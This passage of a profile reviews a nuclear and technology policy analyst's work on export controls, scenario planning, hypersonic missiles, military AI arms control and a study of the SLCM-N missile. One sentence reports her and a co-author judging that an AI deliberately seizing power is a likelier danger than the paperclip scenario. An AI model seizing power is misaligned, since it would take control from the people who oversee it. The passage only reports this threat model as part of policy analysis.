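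The last of these is hard to combine with the first. A customs officer needs to know whether a specific printer requires a license, and a list of threats won't settle that. Faster updates also need political agreement. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine the obstacle was often a diplomatic one that better technical foresight wouldn't have removed.

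Nelson also studied technology sharing. In 2016 she and Ashlyn Anderson wrote in *Foreign Affairs* about defense cooperation between the United States and India. In July 2020 she and Thomas X. Hammes, a colleague at National Defense University, published a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies on cooperation in developing drones and cruise missiles in the Asia-Pacific. In 2021 she and Naoko Aoki won a University of Maryland grant to study how the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) could cooperate on emerging technology.

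### Predicting what technology will do

Nelson's most frequent co-author on technology is Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College. Their joint work is more skeptical than her articles on export controls. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson 2020), which Brookings published before Nelson worked there, examines the use of fictional scenarios to predict how AI and other technologies will affect war.

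Planning based on probabilities works badly when an outcome is so unlikely that planners treat its probability as zero, or when nobody has thought of it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many officials turned to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which means considering what would happen if an event occurred, regardless of how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson think this can be useful, and they cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal officials would clash.

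People who set probabilities aside tend to start judging likelihood again without noticing. A vivid story feels likely, and each added detail makes it feel more likely while making it less so. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance. Frightening scenarios make this worse because fear leads people to ignore the odds altogether.

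Such mistakes can shape policy. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding by the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was never the most likely way for a war to start. Planning for that case encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. They also blame some of the excessive vigilance about Iraq's weapons programs on the "one percent doctrine," the idea that officials should treat a 1% chance of a grave threat as a certainty.

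They advise planners to commission several scenarios, including dull ones, and to change as little about the world as possible in each. A good scenario shouldn't assume a sudden technical breakthrough or an enemy that adopts AI without delays and mistakes. This advice is sensible for military procurement, which is slow, but riskier for AI itself. ChatGPT came out in 2022, and a planner who ruled out breakthroughs in 2020 would have had trouble imagining how quickly such systems would improve.

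Montgomery and Nelson also dismiss the well-known thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity while making paperclips, and call an AI that deliberately seizes power a more likely danger. They may be right, but they had just argued that such probabilities are nearly impossible to calculate. They recommend relying on experts, but one expert they quote, Eliezer Yudkowsky, ridicules his own earlier forecast of when AI would match human abilities.

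### Hypersonic missiles

In May 2023 Montgomery and Nelson applied the same skepticism to the Kinzhal, a missile already in use that Russia had promoted as a hypersonic weapon no defense could stop. Ukraine shot one down with an American Patriot system on May 4, and shot down six more on May 16.

*Ukraine and the Kinzhal* points out that "hypersonic" strictly means only that a missile reaches five times the speed of sound, which the German V-2 did in 1944. Military planners now generally use the word for two newer kinds of weapon. Glide vehicles separate from a rocket and maneuver toward the target, and hypersonic cruise missiles fly under power through the atmosphere. The Kinzhal is an air-launched ballistic missile, so it belongs to neither group.

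If the Kinzhal isn't a true hypersonic weapon, its shootdown is weak evidence about weapons that are. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, made a similar objection and added that the first interception might have been a lucky shot.

The authors' argument about nuclear war is better. Russia and China already have enough long-range ballistic missiles to overwhelm American defenses, so another missile that can get through changes little. The authors concluded that current deployments did not seem to give anyone a new reason to strike first, but acknowledged that this could change.

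They proposed a moratorium on testing glide vehicles, which would be easy to verify because the rockets that launch the vehicles are easy to detect. They thought China might accept because it believed it was ahead and could lock in its lead. That also gives Washington an obvious reason to refuse, unless American officials agree with them that the lead isn't worth much. Other options included keeping nuclear and conventional missiles clearly separate and letting each country accept different limits, perhaps trading one kind of weapon for another.

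### Technology that might help

Six days before the Kinzhal article, Nelson published "Why the United States should prioritize autonomous demining technology" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Demining is a nonlethal military use of autonomy, in which machines find and clear mines by themselves so that people can stay out of the minefield.

Montgomery and Nelson made a wider argument about helpful technology in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in January 2025. Their title, *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, plays on René Magritte's painting of a pipe captioned "This is not a pipe." They consider cyber weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They judge each by whether it favors the defender and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones (distinguishability).

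The two tests come from work on the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its neighbor feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis combined the tests in 1978 to describe four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous, because everyone must prepare to attack | Countries still alarm one another, but can protect themselves fairly cheaply |
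| **They look different** | Attack is tempting, but preparations for it give a warning | Safest, because a peaceful country can arm without frightening others |

Montgomery and Nelson conclude that each of the four technologies could contribute to strategic stability. They think this is more likely if the technology spreads and governments limit the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers.

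A hypothetical example shows why limiting the qualities of weapons might matter more than limiting their numbers. Two neighboring countries have 200 armed drones each. A ceiling of 100 would halve both fleets, but each side could keep its longest-range drones and still threaten the other's capital. A 50-kilometer limit on range would leave both with plenty of drones to stop an invasion at the border, but none that could reach the other's capital. The limit would favor defense, and a long-range drone would be a clear sign of bad intentions.

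Range is much easier to limit than autonomy because it depends partly on a drone's size, engine and fuel. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs a human to approve each attack, but its owner could install different software the next day. Cyber weapons are even harder to limit, because a country that reveals one also reveals the flaw it exploits, which the other side can then fix. So the approach looks most promising for drones and glide vehicles.

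A claim of "potential" is also weak, because almost any weapon could help stability under some conditions. The harder question is how likely those conditions are. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) are more pessimistic in *Introduction*, which opens a set of articles on the subject. They argue that emerging technologies and their spread to new actors call the prospects for strategic stability into question.

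Nelson is alarmed by rules that fail to stop technology from spreading, but skeptical that particular weapons are as decisive as their promoters claim. These views are mostly compatible, because a drone design can spread despite export controls without the drone upsetting the nuclear balance. Her 2015 article reflects both views, treating digital files as a serious problem and printed nuclear weapons as a distant one.

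In 2022 Nelson listed centrifuge components among the things that people might print from shared files, but left out the obstacles she had carefully explained seven years earlier. It is the kind of frightening example that she and Montgomery had warned planners about. In her writing, diffusion was a danger in 2022, but in 2025 it could help stability if suitable limits accompanied it. Both can be true, since a technology that helps defenders does more good if more countries have it, but officials then need to decide which technologies to restrict and which to allow to spread. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), Montgomery goes further than Nelson did and argues that states, export controls and the technologies themselves tend to limit diffusion and its effects.

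### Limits on military AI

AI is the hardest case for these arguments because civilian companies lead its development and it spreads as software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a Center for a New American Security study published a month before ChatGPT appeared, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) drew on history and concluded that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that countries might agree to limit specific uses.

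In their account, an agreement needs to be desirable, which depends mostly on whether the weapon's military value outweighs the horror or instability it causes. It also needs to be feasible. Countries must know exactly what the rule forbids and be able to obey it in wartime and check on one another. It helps if only a few countries have to agree. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked well because it is clear what is forbidden. Early limits on submarine warfare failed because crews could not follow them in practice.

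Scharre and Lamberth emphasize simplicity more than Nelson does. She prefers broad agreements that the parties can adjust, whereas they warn that vague limits lead to widespread use. A limit on one quality of a weapon, such as its range, could satisfy both. They disagree more sharply with the 2025 paper about diffusion. In their view, a weapon that spreads widely is harder to control because more governments have to sign, so limits could come too late if governments wait for a technology to spread.

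Their historical approach still has followers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026) published an article that uses past arms control to assess current proposals for AI. Others have turned to how AI combines with existing weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2025) sees both opportunities and dangers for nuclear security and wants Congress to set up a commission on innovation in the field. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, stresses that military AI is becoming harder to separate from civilian AI just as the old inspection systems disappear. New START expired in February 2026, which also ended the commission where American and Russian officials could raise questions about each other's new weapons.

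## New America: nuclear scenarios, forecasts and AI

After Brookings, Nelson became a senior fellow in New America's Future Security program, working mainly on nuclear and AI futures. In June 2025 New America launched the Future Security Scenarios Lab with Nelson as its director, and she remained a senior fellow. The Future Security program is a partnership with Arizona State University, which lists her as a research fellow. According to her New America biography, she is an adjunct professor at Georgetown. She also advises companies, governments and nonprofits on the risks of sensitive technology.

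The lab's main method is scenario planning, which means working through several plausible futures to test assumptions. In Security Journal Americas' *New America launches FSSL to tackle national security risks*, Nelson said the lab was "not about prediction, it's about preparation." The lab also uses simulations and probability forecasts. Nelson uses the forecasts mainly to judge which scenario the world is moving toward.

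### Threat complacency

In December 2025 the lab published *Threat Complacency and Nuclear Risk*, a report on why public warnings about nuclear danger fail and how conflicting signals from experts contribute. Nelson wrote a companion article for *Foreign Policy*. On March 4, 2026, the lab discussed the report with W. J. Hennigan of *The New York Times* at an online event. Nuclear Watch New Mexico announced the event in *When Nuclear Danger Becomes Background Noise*.

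People seem to be complacent about nuclear war even though they think it could happen. Open Nuclear Network (2024) reported median estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median was 10% among a sample of the American public, 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The public was therefore the most worried group when asked. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed, with the experts' median five times as high.

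Worry about nuclear war leads to little action. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, published a brief arguing that more immediate threats draw attention away from nuclear war, and that the past success of deterrence and arms control may add to complacency. Elected officials then give the subject less time. Private funding for reducing nuclear risk has shrunk to $40–50 million a year, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 30% of the total, left the field in 2024.

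### A missile that divides experts

Nelson's most detailed project at the lab examines why experts disagree about the SLCM-N, a planned American nuclear-armed cruise missile that would be launched from vessels, mainly attack submarines. *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Nelson and Kvaratskhelia, 2026) presents the study. Longview Philanthropy, which supports work on catastrophic risks, funded the project.

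The United States had a similar missile, a nuclear version of the Tomahawk, from the mid-1980s. President George H. W. Bush took it off ships and submarines in 1991, and the Obama administration retired it in 2010. The first Trump administration proposed a successor in 2018, the Biden administration canceled it in 2022, and Congress revived it the next year with a 2034 target for entering service. In 2025 Congress provided $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for its warhead. The public still doesn't know how many the Navy will buy, or whether it will routinely deploy them on submarines or keep them in storage in peacetime.

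Supporters worry about a war in which Russia or China is losing and uses a small nuclear weapon to force a settlement. Russia has roughly ten times as many short-range nuclear weapons as the United States. Supporters fear that an American president would have to choose between a much larger strike and no nuclear response. A submarine already in the region could carry out a smaller nuclear strike within hours, and no ally would have to host the weapon.

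Opponents answer that the United States already has low-yield warheads on submarine-launched ballistic missiles, as well as nuclear bombs and air-launched cruise missiles. They also point out that the same submarines carry conventional cruise missiles, so an adversary that sees one coming can't tell which kind it is and may assume it is nuclear. Each nuclear missile also takes up space that a conventional one could use, and the submarines can't reload at sea.

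### What the experts assumed

In the first phase, the authors interviewed 18 senior nuclear experts, using a guide of about 50 questions. They used five-point scales to score the answers on 19 variables, such as belief in a gap in American deterrence, and then grouped experts with similar scores. They expected two groups but found three, which they call mental models.

| | Confidence | Caution | Contingent |
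|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A rival senses weakness and tests the United States | An accident or misreading leads to nuclear war | Differs between peacetime, crisis and war |
| Not knowing what a submarine carries | Makes rivals careful | Makes rivals assume the worst | Could do either |
| The missile | Fills a gap | Mostly redundant, and risky | Depends on how the Navy deploys it |
| Certainty about these views | High | Lower | Low to moderate |

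A supporter of the missile told the authors that "ambiguity is a feature, not a bug." A critic thought it might sound stabilizing in theory "but not during a crisis." Across the three groups, hardly anyone thought the missile would be decisive, and most thought it would matter more in Asia than in Europe, where American nuclear bombs are already on allied soil.

The authors conclude that the dispute comes from competing mental models rather than disputed facts, so more evidence alone is unlikely to settle it. James Acton and Ankit Panda make a related point about American nuclear strategy as a whole in a July 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment. They write that people who think a nuclear war can be won favor a larger arsenal, while people who think it can't be won see American nuclear power as undiminished.

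That conclusion goes too far, because some of the assumptions are about facts. Researchers could ask people in Japan and South Korea whether the missile would reassure them, and the authors recommend such a study. How Chinese commanders would interpret an incoming cruise missile is also a factual question, though a much harder one to answer. The scoring also included many of the disputed beliefs, so it's no surprise that people in the same group reached similar conclusions. With 18 people in three groups, a few different interviewees might have changed the results.

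Nelson's own theory is close to the Contingent model. The authors describe the Contingent experts as practicing "effective uncertainty management," her own term, and the authors' main finding, that the missile's value depends on conditions, is what these experts already believed. However, the authors note that this group may fail to see when a firm commitment is needed.

### Four versions of the mid-2030s

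In the second phase, participants listed political, military and technological factors that could affect the missile's value, then rated each by how uncertain it was and how much it would matter. The two rated highest were whether technology changes steadily or in disruptive leaps and whether other countries see American nuclear forces as defensive or offensive. Combining them produced four futures, and each participant worked on only one.

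| Future | Technology | US posture looks | The group's view of the missile | The authors' overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Deterrence | Steady | Defensive | Largely redundant, with a few uses | Marginal |
| Assertive Stability | Steady | Offensive | Stabilizing until fighting starts, then dangerous | Most useful here |
| Adaptive Deterrence | Disruptive | Defensive | Stabilizing in peace, crisis and war | Marginal |
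| Technological Coercion | Disruptive | Offensive | Mostly destabilizing, though some members disagreed | Adds to instability |

In the Assertive Stability scenario, allies want proof of American commitment, and China is testing that commitment. Submarines are still hard to find, and leaders think they can predict how a rival will respond. The United States can therefore signal its commitment with a visible new missile without much risk of causing panic. Once a war begins, though, China might fear that the missile is about to strike its command centers, and escalate first.

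The Adaptive Deterrence group quickly agreed that the missile would be stabilizing in every phase and proposed putting it on more kinds of platforms, perhaps even trucks. The authors noticed that the group had barely considered how rivals might react, so they wrote an alternative version in which China reads the submarines' movements as preparation for early nuclear use. Their own overall assessment, which may be better than the group's, rates the missile as marginal in this future.

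Nobody worked on all four futures, so the exercise also can't separate the effect of a future from the effect of the people assigned to it. A group with several firm supporters of the missile would probably have found it useful in any future. Having every group assess at least two futures would have helped.

Some members of the Technological Coercion group proposed a variant in which other countries still saw American forces as restrained. That removes one of the scenario's two defining conditions and makes it very similar to Adaptive Deterrence. The proposal suggests that people find it hard to keep to the terms of a scenario they don't believe in.

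### Fifteen questions about 2035

In the last phase, the authors asked experts for the probability of specific events by 2035. The appendix lists 15 questions, but only 14 are different, because the one about South Korea or Japan getting a nuclear weapon appears twice. The authors mostly discuss the answers in words rather than percentages.

| Development by 2035 | How the authors describe the experts' view |
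|---|---|
| China has more than 1,000 strategic warheads | Strongest agreement, and expected |
| China tries to seize Taiwan | A meaningful probability |
| China threatens nuclear use over Taiwan, or drops its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | Unlikely |
| Russia's doctrine cites American sea-based nuclear weapons to justify a change in its forces | A meaningful probability |
| The United States tests a nuclear weapon | "Nontrivial" |
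| The United States leaves NATO or the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Low |
| South Korea or Japan gets a nuclear weapon | Low |
| Most of the experts think rivals can reliably track American submarines | Plausible |
| Most of the experts think American defenses can stop a small missile attack | Increasingly plausible |

Words such as "nontrivial" are a weak substitute for numbers, since one reader may take the word to mean 5% and another 30%.

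The authors scored each development on how necessary it was to a given future and how much it would limit a government's choices, then used the higher score as its weight. They then looked for patterns without combining the probabilities into a total. Expected changes in weapons and detection suggested disruption, but nuclear threats and broken alliances were unlikely, which suggested restraint. They concluded that Adaptive Deterrence was the most likely future, followed by Assertive Stability, which they considered more fragile.

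So they thought the missile would be most useful in a future other than the one they thought most likely. They explain this by arguing that leaders take more risks when technology is steady, because they trust their own predictions, and become cautious when it is disruptive. A new nuclear option is worth more to a government willing to take risks than to a cautious one. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the forecasts don't test it. The authors rely on the two most likely futures being diagonally opposite on the grid, which would happen a third of the time if two of the four boxes were picked at random.

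The authors ranked Adaptive Deterrence as the most likely future using experts' estimates of the chances of separate events, though they write that the experts themselves judged it the most likely. The participants assigned to Assertive Stability, however, thought their own future was the most plausible.

The evidence for disruption is weaker than it looks. China could build a larger arsenal with existing designs, so doing so wouldn't be a technological breakthrough. The questions about submarines and missile defense concern what most of the participating experts will believe in 2035, not what the technology will be able to do. The evidence that others will see American forces as defensive is weaker still, since no question addresses that directly. The closest is probably the one about Russian doctrine, and its answer suggests otherwise.

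Combining the numbers would have made the reasoning easier to check. In an invented example with only two possible futures, a Chinese nuclear threat has a 60% chance of happening in Technological Coercion and a 10% chance in Adaptive Deterrence. If experts put the overall chance at 20%, then the chance of Technological Coercion, x, follows from:

0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.2, so x = 0.2

If the 60% were 40%, the answer would rise from 20% to about 33%. This shows why the authors wanted to avoid false precision. But their method also depends on guesses, in this case about which events belong to which future, and a reader can't see how much those guesses affect the result.

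They could also have asked a wider range of people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) held three workshops that brought together subject experts and skilled forecasters, partly to find out why their estimates of nuclear escalation differed.

According to an endnote, the experts considered nuclear use by 2035 highly uncertain early in the scenario work, but over time came to treat limited nuclear use as more likely than not. They may have learned something from the discussion, but the vividness of the scenarios may also have made nuclear use seem more likely, a problem Nelson and Alexander Montgomery described in 2020. The list of forecasting questions doesn't include a direct one on nuclear use, so readers have no number to compare with other estimates.

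### After New START

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the United States has no arms control agreement with China, as nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026) noted. The experts made their forecasts before the treaty expired and before that winter's tensions within NATO over Greenland. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia acknowledge both events.

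The treaty never limited missiles like the SLCM-N, so its end did not change the program directly. But Adaptive Deterrence assumes that formal restraints mostly survive, and the last one on American and Russian long-range forces has now ended.

Later events also make it harder to assume that other countries will see American forces as defensive. In September 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was leading a review of nuclear strategy and looking for ways of "expanding options" for the president. The analyst Joe Cirincione warned that this could lower the threshold for nuclear war, according to nuclear-news' *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the opposite argument, that deterring Russia and China at once will take more deployed warheads and new regional weapons. Their disagreement continues one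 that Nelson heard in her interviews.

Her report recommends treating the missile as a hedge and tying decisions about numbers and deployment to signs such as more explicit Chinese nuclear threats, but it doesn't say whether the United States should build it. It also advises officials to settle early how the Navy would use the weapon and to ask allies what reassures them. The advice on numbers and deployment needs more detail, because she and her co-authors set no thresholds. A supporter of the missile would take a Chinese threat as a reason to deploy more, while a critic might take it as a reason to hold back.

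The experts disagreed about whether the United States could trade away the missile in future arms control talks, as it did with the Pershing II in 1987. Some thought Russia might accept limits on its short-range weapons in return. Others doubted that inspectors could verify such a deal, and giving up a missile meant to reassure allies is awkward. The authors think a trade is more realistic when rivalry is limited and arms control is already credible.

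The authors also propose asking the same experts for new forecasts at regular intervals.

### AI and nuclear crises

Nelson's recent work on AI is mostly about how it could confuse people during a crisis. In her guest profile for the podcast *At the Boundary*, she writes that she studies how "digital acceleration and interpretive overload" affect crisis stability. Interpretive overload means roughly that signals arrive faster than people can understand them.

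In their own analysis in the missile report, Nelson and her co-author argue that AI decision-support tools, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles are shortening the time leaders have to decide. They add that fast innovation produces more signals while weakening the shared understanding that rivals use to interpret them, so a move meant to reassure can look like preparation for an attack.

In the Technological Coercion scenario, AI-enabled sensing makes military movements highly visible, and Chinese planners consider automating more of their nuclear decisions. The participants were describing what might happen if technology were disruptive and American forces looked threatening. None of the forecasting questions mentions AI, so the report contains no estimate of how likely these developments are.

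Better sensors can add to confusion. Suppose a navy's analysts check 1,000 ship movements a week and wrongly flag 1% of them as preparations for an attack, which produces 10 false alarms. A new AI system wrongly flags only 0.2%, but it checks 20,000 movements a week, so it produces 40 false alarms, and officers may have less time to deal with each one. A sensor that detects a cruise missile sooner also may not show whether the warhead is nuclear.

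In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) examine AI in the nuclear chain of command. They report that this use of AI is a lower priority at the Pentagon, although work continues on applications such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack. The Pentagon is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and has used it to support operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp welcome China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but think much work remains.

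This is reassuring about machines launching nuclear weapons, but less so about Nelson's concern. A human with full control over a launch can still act on a false alarm. The Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in intelligence work, which also shapes what leaders believe about a rival. An agreement that addressed her concern would have to cover not only the launch order but also warning and analysis, which are harder to verify because they happen inside each country's own computers and intelligence agencies.
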